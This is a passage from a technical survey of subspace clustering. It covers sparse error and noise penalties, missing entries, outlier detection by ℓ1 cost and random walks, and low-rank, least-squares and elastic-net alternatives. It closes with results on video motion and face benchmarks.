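A squared penalty allows a few large errors to dominate the fit. If we fit (1, 1, 1, 1, 11) with a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), minimising the squared error gives a multiple of 3. Minimising the sum of absolute errors gives 1 and leaves the whole error in the last entry. Elhamifar and Vidal therefore use a matrix E for sparse errors and a separate matrix Z for noise:

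minimise ‖C‖₁ + λ_e‖E‖₁ + (λ_z/2)‖Z‖_F²

subject to X = XC + E + Z and diag(C) = 0

Here ‖E‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of E's entries, and ‖Z‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries of Z. Without E, the problem is the Lasso for all points at once, with λ_z = 1/λ.

If λ_e is too small, the cheapest solution treats a whole point as an error. Using x_j with coefficient c adds |c| to the objective and can reduce the error term by at most λ_e|c|‖x_j‖₁, so it can lower the total only if λ_e‖x_j‖₁ is above 1. Elhamifar and Vidal therefore set

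λ_e = α_e/μ_e, where α_e > 1 and μ_e = minᵢ max_{j≠i} ‖x_j‖₁

This makes μ_e the second-largest ℓ1 norm in the dataset. For noise, they set λ_z = α_z/μ_z in the same way, with μ_z = minᵢ max_{j≠i} |x_iᵀx_j|. When there is only noise, any α_z above 1 ensures that every point has a nonzero coefficient. For sparse errors, α_e > 1 is necessary but may not be sufficient, and the analyst still has to choose α_e.

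Errors can also accumulate, because the error in representing x_i includes the errors in its neighbours, multiplied by their coefficients. If 5% of the pixels in every face image are wrong and each image is represented as a combination of nine others, up to half the entries in its column of E can be nonzero, so the column may no longer be sparse. Elhamifar and Vidal give no guarantee for corrupted entries, and Wang and Xu list the problem as open.

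### Missing entries

One way to handle missing entries is to fill them with random values and treat these as sparse errors, but this ignores which entries are known to be missing. Elhamifar and Vidal also suggest keeping only the coordinates that are known for every point, if enough remain. There are rarely enough when entries are missing at random. If 5% are missing from 100 points with 4,096 coordinates each, only about 24 coordinates will be known for every point. With 1,000 points, there will almost certainly be none.

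Tsakiris and Vidal (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Subspace Clustering with Missing Entries*, analyse another approach, which fills missing entries with zeros and then, when representing a point, also sets that point's missing coordinates to zero in all the other points. For example, if (1, 2, ?, 1) comes from the line spanned by (1, 2, 3, 1), filling it gives (1, 2, 0, 1), which is not on that line. Setting the third coordinate of (1, 2, 3, 1) to zero as well makes the two points identical. They prove that this improves performance substantially, even though it discards known values.

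Wang, Aeron and Aggarwal (2016), in *On deterministic conditions for subspace clustering under missing data*, give sufficient conditions for perfect clustering when different points lack different coordinates. With complete data, accurate clustering ensures accurate subspaces, but in their simulations with missing data it did not ensure accurate subspaces or accurate estimates of the missing entries.

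### Detecting outliers by their ℓ1 cost

Soltanolkotabi and Candès flag a point as an outlier when even the smallest ℓ1 norm of coefficients that represent it exactly by the other points is large. A typical unit vector in d dimensions has coordinates of size about 1/√d, whose absolute values sum to about √d. The smallest norm is therefore of order √d for a point on a well-sampled d-dimensional subspace and of order √D for a random outlier in the D-dimensional ambient space. For D = 4,096 and d = 10, √d is about 3.2 and √D is 64.

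The algorithm discards every point whose coefficient vector has an ℓ1 norm above a threshold and clusters the rest. The threshold is √D times a factor that depends on γ = (N − 1)/D, because with more points, any vector can be represented with a smaller norm. This factor is √(2/(πγ)) for γ between 1 and e, and √(2/(πe log γ)) for larger γ. With 10,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is about 33, although the proof requires a lower threshold, about 20. In the running example, with 100 points per dimension, the theory bounds the inliers' norms by about 5.9, well below both thresholds.

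Let N₀ be the number of outliers and N₁ the number of inliers. With high probability, the algorithm detects every outlier if

N₀ < e^(c√D)/D − N₁

where c is an unspecified constant. This holds for any arrangement of subspaces. If the inliers are random points on their subspaces, the algorithm also keeps all of them with high probability, provided that

N₀ < Dρ^(c₂D/d) − N₁

The constant c₂ is about 0.0027 when ρ is large. In the running example, this condition allows about 650,000 outliers alongside 10,000 inliers.

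These results assume that the outliers are independent and uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, and that the inliers have no noise. However low the noise level, representing a noisy inlier exactly can require coefficients with an ℓ1 norm of order √D, because the inlier's component outside the span of the subspaces is only noise, and the other inliers' noise is just as small. The Lasso can avoid fitting the noise, but the theorem does not cover the Lasso version.

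### Detecting outliers with a random walk

An inlier's representation should use only other inliers, whereas an outlier's usually uses both inliers and outliers. *Provable Self-Representation Based Outlier Detection in a Union of Subspaces* (You, Robinson and Vidal, 2017) uses this difference to detect outliers with a random walk. The walk moves from x_i to x_j with probability |c_ji|/‖c_i‖₁, where c_ji is the coefficient of x_j in the representation of x_i. Once the walk reaches an inlier, it cannot return to an outlier. For example, if every outlier gives half its weight to inliers, the probability that the walk is still at an outlier halves with each step.

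The algorithm starts the walk at a random point, averages each point's probability over 1,000 steps, and flags points whose average is close to zero. Averaging is necessary because the walk would alternate indefinitely between two points that use only each other. You et al. also add a penalty on squared coefficients to the Lasso, so that each point uses more neighbours.

The method provably identifies the outliers exactly, in the limit of infinitely many steps of the walk, if three conditions hold. Every inlier must have a subspace-preserving representation, the walk must be able to get from any point on a subspace to any other point on it, and every group of outliers must have an edge leading out of the group.

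The connectivity condition for inliers is stricter than the one for clustering because the edges now have directions. In the earlier example of points on a line at distances 1, 2 and 5 from the origin, the similarity graph joins all three. But the point at distance 1 does not appear in the representation of either other point, so the walk leaves it and never returns, and the algorithm flags it as an outlier. Chong You and colleagues avoid this case by rescaling points to unit length, but the same thing can happen to any inlier that appears in no other inlier's representation.

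They compared the two detectors on images by measuring the probability that each gives a random outlier a higher outlier score than a random inlier. Guessing would result in a probability of 0.5.

| Inliers | ℓ1 cost | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Faces of one person | 0.844 | 0.986 |
| Faces of three people | 0.848 | 0.985 |
| One category of varied photographs | 0.772 | 0.948 |
| Five categories of varied photographs | 0.774 | 0.913 |
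| Seven objects, each photographed from many angles | 0.991 | 0.996 |

The random walk was much better on the faces and varied photographs, but only slightly better on the objects. In the face and object tests, however, no two outlier images showed the same person or object, so the outliers were unlikely to form groups.

### When outliers or noise have structure

If the outliers resemble one another, the ℓ1 cost can fail to distinguish them from inliers. Two nearly identical outliers can represent each other at a cost of about 1, which is less than the 3.2 expected for a ten-dimensional inlier. More generally, outliers that fill a low-dimensional subspace evenly have low costs for the same reason that inliers do.

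The random walk can still find nearly identical outliers if they give some weight to inliers. Suppose each point in a nearly identical pair gives 95% of its weight to the other and 5% to inliers. A walk that starts in the pair spends only about 2% of the first 1,000 steps there, so the algorithm can flag both points. If the two points give weight only to each other, the walk never leaves and the algorithm treats them as inliers. Text repeated across many documents could produce groups like this in a language model's activations.

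Noise that many points share is also more harmful than independent noise. In 4,096 dimensions, two independent noise vectors of length 0.3 typically have an inner product of about 0.0014. If both points have the same noise vector, the inner product is 0.09 in any dimension. The guarantees for random noise then no longer apply, and only the worst-case limit remains, which is about 0.003 in the running example. Subtracting the mean can remove an offset that all the points share, but not one that affects only some of them.

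A large enough group of similar outliers may fit the definition of another subspace. There is then no basis in the model for discarding the group, and the analyst has to use other information to decide whether it is a real category or an artefact of how the data were collected.

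## Low-rank and least-squares alternatives to sparsity

Sparse subspace clustering can split a subspace because each point uses so few others. Several methods keep self-expression but change the penalty so that each point uses more. They all fit one template, which Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Subspace Clustering Networks*, write in roughly this form:

minimise f(C) subject to X = XC

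When the data are noisy, a penalty on the reconstruction error replaces the requirement that the data be reconstructed exactly. The coefficient matrix must have a zero diagonal when minimizing the ℓ1 norm, but this constraint is optional when minimizing the nuclear norm or the sum of squared coefficients.

### The nuclear norm

*Robust Recovery of Subspace Structures by Low-Rank Representation* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2010) presents low-rank representation, a method for finding a matrix C of low rank. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and its usual convex substitute is their sum, called the nuclear norm.

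In *Robust and Efficient Subspace Segmentation via Least Squares Regression*, Lu, Min and colleagues (2014) use two perpendicular lines to show that minimising the rank itself would not be enough. One line contains (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the other contains (0, 1) and (0, 2). In one minimum-rank solution, the representation of (1, 0) includes (0, 1) with coefficient 1 and (0, 2) with coefficient −0.5. These contributions cancel, but the coefficients still create false edges between the lines. Deleting all the coefficients between the lines leaves the rank at 2 but lowers the nuclear norm from about 5.4 to 2.5.

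Without noise, the nuclear-norm problem has an explicit solution. Let X = UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of X, keeping only the r nonzero singular values, so that V has N rows and r perpendicular unit columns. Multiplying X = XC by Σ⁻¹Uᵀ gives Vᵀ = VᵀC. Every solution therefore has the form

C = VVᵀ + R, where VᵀR = 0

Hence CᵀC = VVᵀ + RᵀR. Adding R cannot lower any singular value, and it raises at least one unless R is zero. VVᵀ is therefore the unique minimiser, as Wei and Lin (2010) prove in *Analysis and Improvement of Low Rank Representation for Subspace segmentation*.

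Costeira and Kanade had already used VVᵀ in 1998, under the name "shape interaction matrix", to separate moving objects in video. On clean data, low-rank representation is the same as their method, so its main contribution is how it handles errors.

### Why the subspaces must be independent

Row i of V is the data point x_i after the linear map Σ⁻¹Uᵀ, which gives the data the same spread in every direction. Each entry of VVᵀ is the inner product of two mapped points. If the subspaces are independent and the points span them, the map makes the subspaces perpendicular, however small the angles between them were. Entries for points in different subspaces are then zero, so when the points are sorted by subspace, VVᵀ is block-diagonal, with one block per subspace.

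This cannot happen unless the subspaces are independent. The mapped points span r dimensions, so mutually perpendicular subspaces in that span have dimensions that add up to at most r. If the original subspaces are not independent, their dimensions add up to more than r, so some entries between subspaces must be nonzero.

The three lines at 60° to one another, with two opposite points on each, show the difference from ℓ1 minimisation. These points are spread equally in every direction, so VVᵀ is XᵀX/3. Its entries have absolute value 1/3 for points on the same line and 1/6 for points on different lines. Each point has one partner on its own line and four points on the other lines, so two thirds of its total edge weight goes to the wrong lines, whereas ℓ1 minimisation gives them no weight.

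The false entries may be small when the subspaces are only slightly dependent. Liu and colleagues built 11 disjoint 20-dimensional subspaces in a 200-dimensional space and reported that VVᵀ was close enough to block-diagonal for accurate clustering. This example is weak evidence, because they describe drawing only 20 points from each subspace. Any 20 points lie on some subspace of at most 20 dimensions, so any division of the data into groups of 20 fits the model as well as the true grouping does.

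### Least squares and the grouping effect

Least-squares regression, which Lu and colleagues propose, penalises the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared entries of C. This also equals the sum of the squared singular values, so the argument for the nuclear norm applies here too. Without noise or the zero-diagonal rule, both penalties give exactly VVᵀ. For noisy data, Lu and colleagues minimise

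‖X − XC‖_F² + λ‖C‖_F²

and obtain the solution directly:

C = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

When the diagonal of the coefficient matrix is constrained to zero, the regularized least-squares solution is c_ij = −m_ij/m_jj for i ≠ j, where M = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹. A single matrix inversion therefore gives the coefficients of every point. On 640 face images, this took 0.1 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for low-rank representation and 4.8 seconds for sparse subspace clustering.

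Peng, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Connections Between Nuclear Norm and Frobenius Norm Based Representations*, show that the two penalties differ little when the error term is a sum of squares. Both solutions weight each column of V according to its singular value σ. Least squares uses the weight σ²/(σ² + λ). The nuclear norm, with a matching setting, uses 1 − λ/σ² when σ² is above λ and zero otherwise. For σ² = 10λ, the weights are 0.91 and 0.90. For σ² = λ/2, they are 0.33 and 0, so the nuclear norm discards weak directions that least squares only shrinks.

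Lu and colleagues attribute the success of least squares to a grouping effect, by which similar points get similar coefficients. Suppose y is the point to represent, and all points have length 1. At the optimum, the coefficient of x_i is its inner product with the remaining error, divided by λ. The error is no longer than y, so

|c_i − c_j| ≤ ‖x_i − x_j‖/λ

Two points 10° apart are at distance 0.17, so with λ = 1 their coefficients differ by at most 0.17. ℓ1 minimisation may instead give all the weight to one of them. For λ = 0.005, about the value that worked best in the video tests, the bound is 35, which is too loose to be useful. The actual difference can still be small, because a smaller λ usually leaves a smaller error. The grouping effect also has a drawback near points where subspaces intersect, because it depends on how close two points are and not on whether they share a subspace.

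### Corrupted points

To handle points that lie far from every subspace, Liu and colleagues add a matrix E of errors:

minimise ‖C‖_* + λ‖E‖₂,₁ subject to X = XC + E

Here ‖C‖_* is the nuclear norm of C, and ‖E‖₂,₁ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of E's columns. The second penalty can make whole columns of E exactly zero, so only a few points have errors, and these are the suspected outliers.

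*Exact Subspace Segmentation and Outlier Detection by Low-Rank Representation* (2011) proves that this works exactly if the share of outliers is below a threshold that depends on the data. For a suitable λ, the nonzero columns of E then correspond exactly to the outliers. The solution C usually differs from the VVᵀ of the clean points, but its column space is enough to compute that matrix. The threshold is higher when the clean points span fewer dimensions. In a simulation with 200 points on five four-dimensional subspaces in 200 dimensions, plus 50 outliers, any λ from 0.16 to 0.34 gave the exact answer.

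The method can also repair a corrupted point that belongs to a subspace. When Liu and colleagues added errors about 0.7 times as large as the data, the corrupted points remained connected to their own subspaces. With errors 3.5 times as large, the method treated those points as outliers.

The theorem is of little help when the subspace dimensions add up to more than D. The subspaces then cannot be independent, so even a perfectly recovered VVᵀ contains false edges. The clean points will often span the whole space too, in which case no point can count as an outlier, because the theorem requires outliers to lie outside that span. In a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations, 410 ten-dimensional subspaces would exceed D. Under the superposition hypothesis, features outnumber dimensions, so the total would exceed D even if every feature were one-dimensional.

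A separate weakness is that the method represents the data using the corrupted points themselves. Wei and Lin instead split X into a low-rank matrix and a matrix with few nonzero columns, then compute VVᵀ from the low-rank part. In their simulations this was more accurate as the share of outliers grew. *Relations among Some Low Rank Subspace Recovery Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2014) proves that cleaning first in this way also solves the joint problem of cleaning and representing the data, provided the cleaning step minimises the rank exactly. In practice that step uses the nuclear norm, because minimising the rank is NP-hard. Cleaning mainly removes errors that point out of the span of the clean data, so it too removes little when that span is the whole space.

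### The elastic net

The elastic net mixes the ℓ1 norm with the sum of squares. For each point x, You, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Oracle Based Active Set Algorithm for Scalable Elastic Net Subspace Clustering*, minimise

λ‖c‖₁ + ((1 − λ)/2)‖c‖² + (γ/2)‖x − Xc‖²

over coefficients that exclude x itself. Setting λ = 1 gives the ℓ1 method for noisy data, and λ = 0 gives least squares.

For λ between 0 and 1, let δ = γ(x − Xc) be the scaled error of the solution c, which You and colleagues call the oracle point. Another data point x_j gets a nonzero coefficient exactly when |⟨x_j, δ⟩| > λ. If the data have unit length, the chosen points lie in two opposite caps of the sphere, centred on the directions of δ and −δ. Larger caps give more edges. To check for false edges, we can compute δ using only the points in x's own subspace. The full solution has no false edges exactly when the resulting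 caps contain no points from other subspaces.

In the example with lines at −θ, 0° and θ, if the fit is exact, the middle line has no false edges whenever λ is at least cos θ. This threshold is 0.5 at θ = 60° but 0.985 at θ = 10°, which leaves almost no weight for the squared term.

More generally, You and colleagues prove that x has no false edges if the absolute cosine of the angle between δ and every outside point is at most

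r² / (r + (1 − λ)/λ)

where r is the inradius of the other points in x's subspace. For r = 0.5, the limit is 0.41 at λ = 0.9 and 0.17 at λ = 0.5. As λ approaches 1, it approaches r, the limit in the ℓ1 condition.

They also prove a less demanding version that replaces r with κ, the absolute cosine of the angle between δ and the nearest point in the same subspace. If κ = 0.9, the limit at λ = 0.9 rises from 0.41 to 0.80. The data then need to cover the subspace well only near δ, rather than in every direction. Unlike the inradius, κ is easy to compute when the labels are known.

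Lowering λ does not always enlarge the caps, as a small counterexample by You and colleagues shows. In their tests on real images, where they tuned each method for accuracy, lowering λ did not always add many edges. On 11,554 face images, each image used about 82 others with the elastic net and 20 with the ℓ1 norm, while a low-rank method used all 11,553. The elastic net and the ℓ1 norm used 27 and 25 on 70,000 handwritten digits, and 6 and 7 on 7,200 photographs of objects.

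### Combining the nuclear and ℓ1 norms

Wang, Xu and Leng, in *Provable Subspace Clustering* (2013), minimise ‖C‖_* + λ‖C‖₁ with a zero diagonal, hoping to combine the density of low-rank representation with the accuracy of ℓ1 minimisation. They prove that there are no false edges if, for every subspace,

μ(1 + λ) < λr

Here r is the smallest inradius, and μ is a version of the incoherence adapted to this penalty. For very large λ, the condition becomes μ < r, as for the ℓ1 norm alone. At λ = 1, μ must be less than half of r. As λ approaches zero, μ must be 0, which is always true for independent subspaces. The paper also gives a condition that uses singular values instead of the inradius, which makes it practical to check when the labels are known.

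The density result is much narrower. It applies only to independent subspaces and to the nuclear norm alone, without the zero-diagonal constraint. If the points come from a continuous distribution and a subspace contains more points than its dimension, every entry in that subspace's block of VVᵀ is nonzero with probability one. Wang, Xu and Leng only suspected that the zero-diagonal version would also be dense. No theorem gives a λ that guarantees both correct edges and a connected graph within each subspace.

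Nonzero entries can also be too weak to keep a subspace's points in one cluster. In the earlier example of two circles in four dimensions, VVᵀ connects the circles, but the edges between them are at most about 0.28 times as strong as the strongest edge within a circle.

They simulated the trade-off on 11 random ten-dimensional subspaces in 50 dimensions, with 50 points on each. At λ = 0, the false coefficients had 3.4 times the total size of the correct ones. The ratio fell to 0.06 at λ = 1 and 0.03 at λ = 10,000, but the coefficients within each subspace became more concentrated on a few points. Even with six subspaces, whose dimensions add up to only 60, λ = 0 produced false edges.

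The low-rank end of the λ range worked better when the subspaces were independent but the points on one of them were unevenly spread. In that test, 30 of the 33 points on a six-dimensional subspace came from two three-dimensional subspaces inside it. Every λ gave a graph with no false edges, but the ℓ1 end almost split the points on the six-dimensional subspace into two groups.

In a later version of the paper, Wang, Xu and Leng conclude that the sum of squares makes the graph denser just as effectively as the nuclear norm, and with much less computation. This favours the elastic net over their own combination of the nuclear and ℓ1 norms.

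### The penalties compared

The table covers noiseless guarantees, and assumes that the points on each subspace still span it when any one of them is left out.

| Penalty | When it guarantees no false edges | Density of the graph | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm | Independent subspaces, and some disjoint or intersecting ones | Usually at most d neighbours chosen per point | One sparse problem per point |
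| Nuclear norm | Independent subspaces | Dense | One singular value decomposition for clean data, or one per iteration with corrupted points |
| Squared Frobenius norm | Independent subspaces | Dense | One matrix inversion |
| Elastic net | Some disjoint or intersecting subspaces, under stricter conditions as λ falls | Adjustable, often denser than with ℓ1 | A series of small problems per point |
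| Nuclear norm plus ℓ1 norm | Independent subspaces, and some disjoint or intersecting ones if λ is large enough | Between the two in simulations | A decomposition of an N × N matrix in every iteration |

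## Evidence from moving objects and faces

Elhamifar and Vidal tested sparse subspace clustering on tracked points in video and on photographs of faces. The physics of cameras and reflected light predicts that each group in these data will lie near a subspace, and how many dimensions that subspace will have, whereas for most datasets an analyst can't know in advance whether the points lie near subspaces.

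### Why the tracks of a rigid object lie in a subspace

A tracking program follows a point through F frames of video and records its two image coordinates in each. The point's track is the vector of these 2F numbers, so D = 2F. Sugaya, Matsushita and Kanatani show in *Removing Mistracking of Multibody Motion Video Database Hopkins155* why all the tracks from one rigid object lie in a subspace of at most four dimensions.

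Attach a set of axes to the object. Because the object is rigid, each of its points keeps the same coordinates (a, b, c) along these axes throughout the video. If the axes start at t_f in frame f and point along i_f, j_f and k_f, the position of the point in that frame is

r_f = t_f + a i_f + b j_f + c k_f

An affine camera converts this position into image coordinates by multiplying it by a 2 × 3 matrix A_f and adding a shift s_f:

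(x_f, y_f) = A_f r_f + s_f = (A_f t_f + s_f) + a A_f i_f + b A_f j_f + c A_f k_f

Stacking the frames turns each of the four terms into a vector with 2F entries, so the whole track is

p = m₀ + a m₁ + b m₂ + c m₃

The vectors m₀ to m₃ depend on the camera and the motion but are the same for every point on the object. The object's tracks therefore all lie in the span of these four vectors, however long the video is. Since the coefficient of m₀ is always 1, the tracks also lie in an affine subspace of at most three dimensions.

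The affine camera is an approximation because it ignores that nearer things look larger. It is accurate when the differences in depth within an object are small compared with its distance from the camera.

Simple motions need fewer dimensions and are harder to separate. If an object slides across the image without turning, a point at (a, b) moves to (a + u_f, b + v_f) in frame f, and its track is

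(u₁, v₁, u₂, v₂, …) + a(1, 0, 1, 0, …) + b(0, 1, 0, 1, …)

Two sliding objects differ only in the first vector. Their tracks lie on parallel planes, and the linear subspaces that contain these planes share two dimensions. The two parallel lines in the earlier affine example had the same arrangement, and ℓ1 minimisation created false edges at their ends. According to Sugaya and colleagues, almost all natural motions are of this kind or close to it.

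### Why photographs of one face lie near a subspace

The argument for faces assumes a fixed pose and a Lambertian surface, an idealised matte surface that looks equally bright from every viewing direction. Suppose the vector s points towards the light and its length is the light's strength. A patch of skin that reflects a fraction ρ of the light and faces in the direction n then has brightness

ρ max(0, n · s)

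If the light reaches every patch, the maximum has no effect and the brightness is linear in the three entries of s. Every image is then a combination of the same three images, so the images lie in a three-dimensional subspace.

Patches that face away from the light are in attached shadow. Their brightness is zero where the linear formula would make it negative, and the affected pixels change as the light moves. Basri and Jacobs showed that the images of a convex object still lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. The formula max(0, n · s) varies smoothly enough with n that a few simple functions, the spherical harmonics, approximate it well. The first four, one constant and three linear, capture 87.5% of its squared size, averaged over all directions. Adding the five quadratic ones raises this to 99.2%. Multiplying each of these nine functions by ρ at every pixel gives nine images whose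 combinations approximate the face under any lighting.

A face is not convex, so the nose can also cast a shadow on the cheek. *Nine Points of Light* reports that a fairly low-dimensional subspace still fits the images well when both kinds of shadow are present. But a cast shadow can make a small group of pixels much darker than predicted from the nine images, and a shiny patch can make them much brighter. Elhamifar and Vidal account for both errors with their sparse error matrix E.

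### Checking the predictions

*A Benchmark for the Comparison of 3-D Motion Segmentation Algorithms* (Tron and Vidal, 2007) introduced the Hopkins 155 video dataset. It has 120 videos with two motions and 35 with three, and the background can count as a motion. The videos average about 30 frames, with an average of 266 tracks for two motions and 398 for three. Chen and Lerman describe 104 of the videos as indoor checkerboard scenes filmed under controlled conditions and 38 as outdoor traffic scenes. More than 150 articles had used the dataset by 2016, according to Boston University's *Motion segmentation* (2016).

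The face dataset, Extended Yale B, has 64 frontal photographs of each of 38 people, taken under different lighting. Elhamifar and Vidal shrank the photographs to 48 × 42 pixels, so D = 2,016.

Computing singular values separately for each true group tests how well the model fits the data. For several motions, the first four singular values were clearly above zero and the rest were very close to it. Subtracting each motion's mean left only three clearly above zero, as the affine version of the model predicts. For the faces, the singular values dropped steeply up to about the ninth and then declined slowly, which indicates a nine-dimensional subspace plus substantial errors.

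The principal angles were small in both datasets, below 10° for the motions and between 10° and 20° for the faces. A larger difference was that almost every track had its few nearest neighbours in its own group, which was not true of the photographs. The videos are therefore a weak test of whether self-expression improves on simple closeness, and the faces are a better one.

### Results on video

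The table gives the average share of tracks that each method in Elhamifar and Vidal's comparison put in the wrong group. Local subspace affinity fits a subspace to each point and its nearest neighbours, then compares these subspaces. Low-rank subspace clustering is related to low-rank representation, but also estimates a noise-free version of the data.

| Method | Two motions | Three motions | All videos |
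|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 1.52% | 4.40% | 2.18% |
| Low-rank representation, post-processed | 2.13% | 4.03% | 2.56% |
| Spectral curvature clustering | 2.89% | 8.25% | 4.10% |
| Low-rank subspace clustering | 3.69% | 7.69% | 4.59% |
| Local subspace affinity | 4.23% | 7.02% | 4.86% |
| Low-rank representation | 4.10% | 9.89% | 5.41% |

The sparse method had the lowest overall error, but it misgrouped only about one fewer track per video than post-processed low-rank representation, and it did slightly worse on videos with three motions. Both methods had a median error of zero, so they grouped every track correctly in at least half of the videos, and their average errors came from a minority of difficult ones.

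Differences this small can depend on implementation. Chen and Lerman ran spectral curvature clustering in six configurations and reported errors of 1.41% for two motions and 4.85% for three. The average error, weighted by the number of videos, is 2.19%, practically the same as the sparse method's. Elhamifar and Vidal's 2009 scores also differ from these, mainly because they used a different projection and solver.

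An error in published code had a larger effect. Elhamifar and Vidal found that the original low-rank representation code computed the misclassification rate incorrectly. With a correct function, the overall error of the post-processed method was 2.56% instead of the published 1.59%. The published error rates for low-rank subspace clustering were also too low because they relied on the same faulty function. *Motion Segmentation by Exploiting Complementary Geometric Models* (Xu, Cheong and Li, 2018) still lists 1.59% for low-rank representation, next to figures for two and three motions that would average 2.15%.

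The comparison also gave the methods information that an analyst might lack. They were given the true number of motions, and most had settings chosen separately for video and for faces, including subspace dimensions for the curvature and local methods. The choice of setting mattered little for the sparse method on video, where its error stayed below 2.5% over a wide range of λ_z.

Self-expression was not necessary for a low error either. In *Nearness to Local Subspace Algorithm for Subspace and Motion Segmentation*, Aldroubi and Sekmen (2010) had already reported an overall error of 0.76% with a method based on local subspaces, which Elhamifar and Vidal did not include in their comparison. This result fits Elhamifar and Vidal's finding that a track's near neighbours usually belong to the same motion.

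Later methods left little room for improvement. *Robust Subspace Clustering via Smoothed Rank Approximation* (2015) reports errors of 1.32% for two motions and 2.60% for three, using a closer substitute for the rank than the nuclear norm. *Structured Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2016) reports only a minor gain over the sparse method and attributes the gain's small size to the low noise in the dataset. *Adaptive Low-Rank Kernel Subspace Clustering* (2017) attributes its gain mainly to videos that do not quite fit the affine camera model. Xu and colleagues lowered the error to 0.31% by combining three models of how points move between frames.

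An error of 0.31% is about one misclassified track per video, so mistakes in the data matter. Sugaya and colleagues found tracks that began on the background and continued on a passing vehicle. Their algorithm had failed on three of 35 natural scenes with two motions. Removing the bad tracks raised accuracy to 100% on two of these scenes, while the third needed a better starting point for the algorithm.

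### Results on faces

Elhamifar and Vidal split the 38 people into three groups of ten and one of eight, then averaged the errors over every set of a given number of people from the same group.

| Method | 2 people | 3 people | 5 people | 8 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 1.86% | 3.10% | 4.31% | 5.85% | 10.94% |
| Low-rank representation, post-processed | 2.54% | 4.21% | 6.90% | 14.34% | 22.92% |
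| Low-rank subspace clustering | 5.32% | 8.47% | 12.24% | 23.72% | 30.36% |
| Low-rank representation | 9.52% | 19.52% | 34.16% | 41.19% | 38.85% |
| Spectral curvature clustering | 16.62% | 38.16% | 58.90% | 66.11% | 73.02% |
| Local subspace affinity | 32.80% | 52.29% | 58.02% | 59.19% | 60.42% |

On face images, the sparse method clearly leads, and its lead grows with the number of people. The two lowest-ranked methods do not explicitly handle corrupted pixels, and local subspace affinity also depends on near neighbours.

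The last column, for ten people, is less reliable than the others because the design allows only three selections of ten people, compared with 163 of two. The sparse method's median error there was 5.63% and its average was 10.94%, so one of the three trials must have had an error between about 22% and 27%.

To find out how much of the error came from shadows and reflections, Elhamifar and Vidal cleaned each person's photographs separately with robust PCA, which splits a matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part. The error for ten people then fell to 0.89% for sparse subspace clustering, 0.15% for low-rank representation and zero for low-rank subspace clustering. Spectral curvature clustering still misclassified 63.80% of the images, and local subspace affinity 35.31%.

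This cleaning uses the labels and pushes each person's images onto a low-dimensional subspace, so the results on the cleaned images show how well the methods work when the model holds almost exactly. They also suggest that the subspaces are close to independent, which is plausible because ten nine-dimensional subspaces need only 90 of the 2,016 dimensions to be independent. If so, the sparse method's lead on the original photographs comes from how it handles corrupted pixels rather than from its ability to separate dependent subspaces.

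Cleaning all the photographs together with robust PCA needs no labels, but it slightly raised the sparse method's error, to 2.09% for two people and 11.46% for ten. Elhamifar and Vidal suggest that robust PCA pulls the images towards one common subspace and so brings different people's images closer together. Deep networks have since achieved lower errors on these faces.

### When the data no longer fit the physics

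Sugaya and colleagues wrote in 2013 that perspective was not a concern, because a camera that films several moving objects for some time is usually far from them. The affine approximation fails for cameras on cars, however, because the visible background can stretch from a few metres away to the horizon.

Xu and colleagues tested motion segmentation on 22 clips of 10 to 20 frames, filmed from moving cars. Assigning every track to the background gave an error of 27.95%. Sparse subspace clustering and low-rank representation did worse, with errors of 33.88% and 33.67%. Their own combined methods, designed for scenes with strong perspective, had errors of about 8%.

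Perspective was probably not the only cause. Many tracks were incomplete, and Xu and colleagues filled in the missing entries before running the two subspace methods. On an earlier set of clips, the sparse method's error was 9.68% for nine clips with strong perspective but 17.22% for twelve with missing data. Short clips also leave little room for separate subspaces. Over ten frames, a track has only 20 coordinates, so five motions of four dimensions each could fill the whole 20-dimensional space.

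The low errors on Hopkins 155 and Extended Yale B are good evidence that sparse subspace clustering can separate groups that lie near low-dimensional subspaces, even when the angles between the subspaces are small, but not that other data have this structure. Many other kinds of data have no equivalent of the camera equations, so an analyst does not know what dimension to expect, or whether each data point comes from a single source, as a track comes from one object and a photograph shows one face.

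Spectral clustering returns L groups for any dataset, as it did on the driving clips, so running the algorithm does not settle the question either. Elhamifar and Vidal had the labels, so they could check the singular values of each true group. An analyst with unlabelled data can check only the groups the algorithm returns, and a rapid fall in their singular values is weaker evidence because the algorithm selects points that can represent one another.

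## Curved clusters: sparse manifold clustering and deep networks

Many natural groups of data are curved. Ji and colleagues ran tests on image collections that include photographs of objects on a turntable, taken at every 5° of rotation. Each photograph of an object depends only on the angle, so that object's photographs lie along a closed curve. A curve is a one-dimensional manifold because any small enough piece of it is nearly a straight line. Similarly, the surface of a sphere is a two-dimensional manifold because small pieces of it are nearly flat.

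A flat subspace can contain a curve. The days of the week, for example, can form a circle in a language model and still occupy a two-dimensional subspace, because a circle lies in a plane. Subspace models have difficulty when several curves lie in the same subspace, or when one curve bends through so many dimensions that the smallest subspace containing it is almost the whole space.

Two interleaved half circles in the plane show the problem with curved clusters. One is the upper half of a circle centred on (0, 0), and the other is the lower half of a circle centred on (1, 0.5). Both circles have radius 1, and each half contains 19 points, 10° apart. The points in each cluster span the whole plane, so both clusters have the same subspace and a union-of-subspaces model cannot separate them.

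Affine sparse subspace clustering fails at the left end of the lower curve, (0, 0.5). This point is halfway between (−0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, 0.5) on the upper curve, so weights of ½ on those two points reproduce it with the lowest possible ℓ1 norm, 1. All the other points on its own curve lie to its right, so any combination of them that reproduces it needs negative coefficients and has an ℓ1 norm above 1. More data would not help, because the wrong combination would still have the lowest norm.

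*Beyond Linear Subspace Clustering*, by Abdolali and Gillis (2021), surveys a decade of attempts to extend self-expression to such data. *Robust Multi-Manifold Clustering via Simplex Paths* (2025) treats assigning points to manifolds as the first step towards a compact description, after which an analyst can model each manifold separately.

### Sparse manifold clustering and embedding

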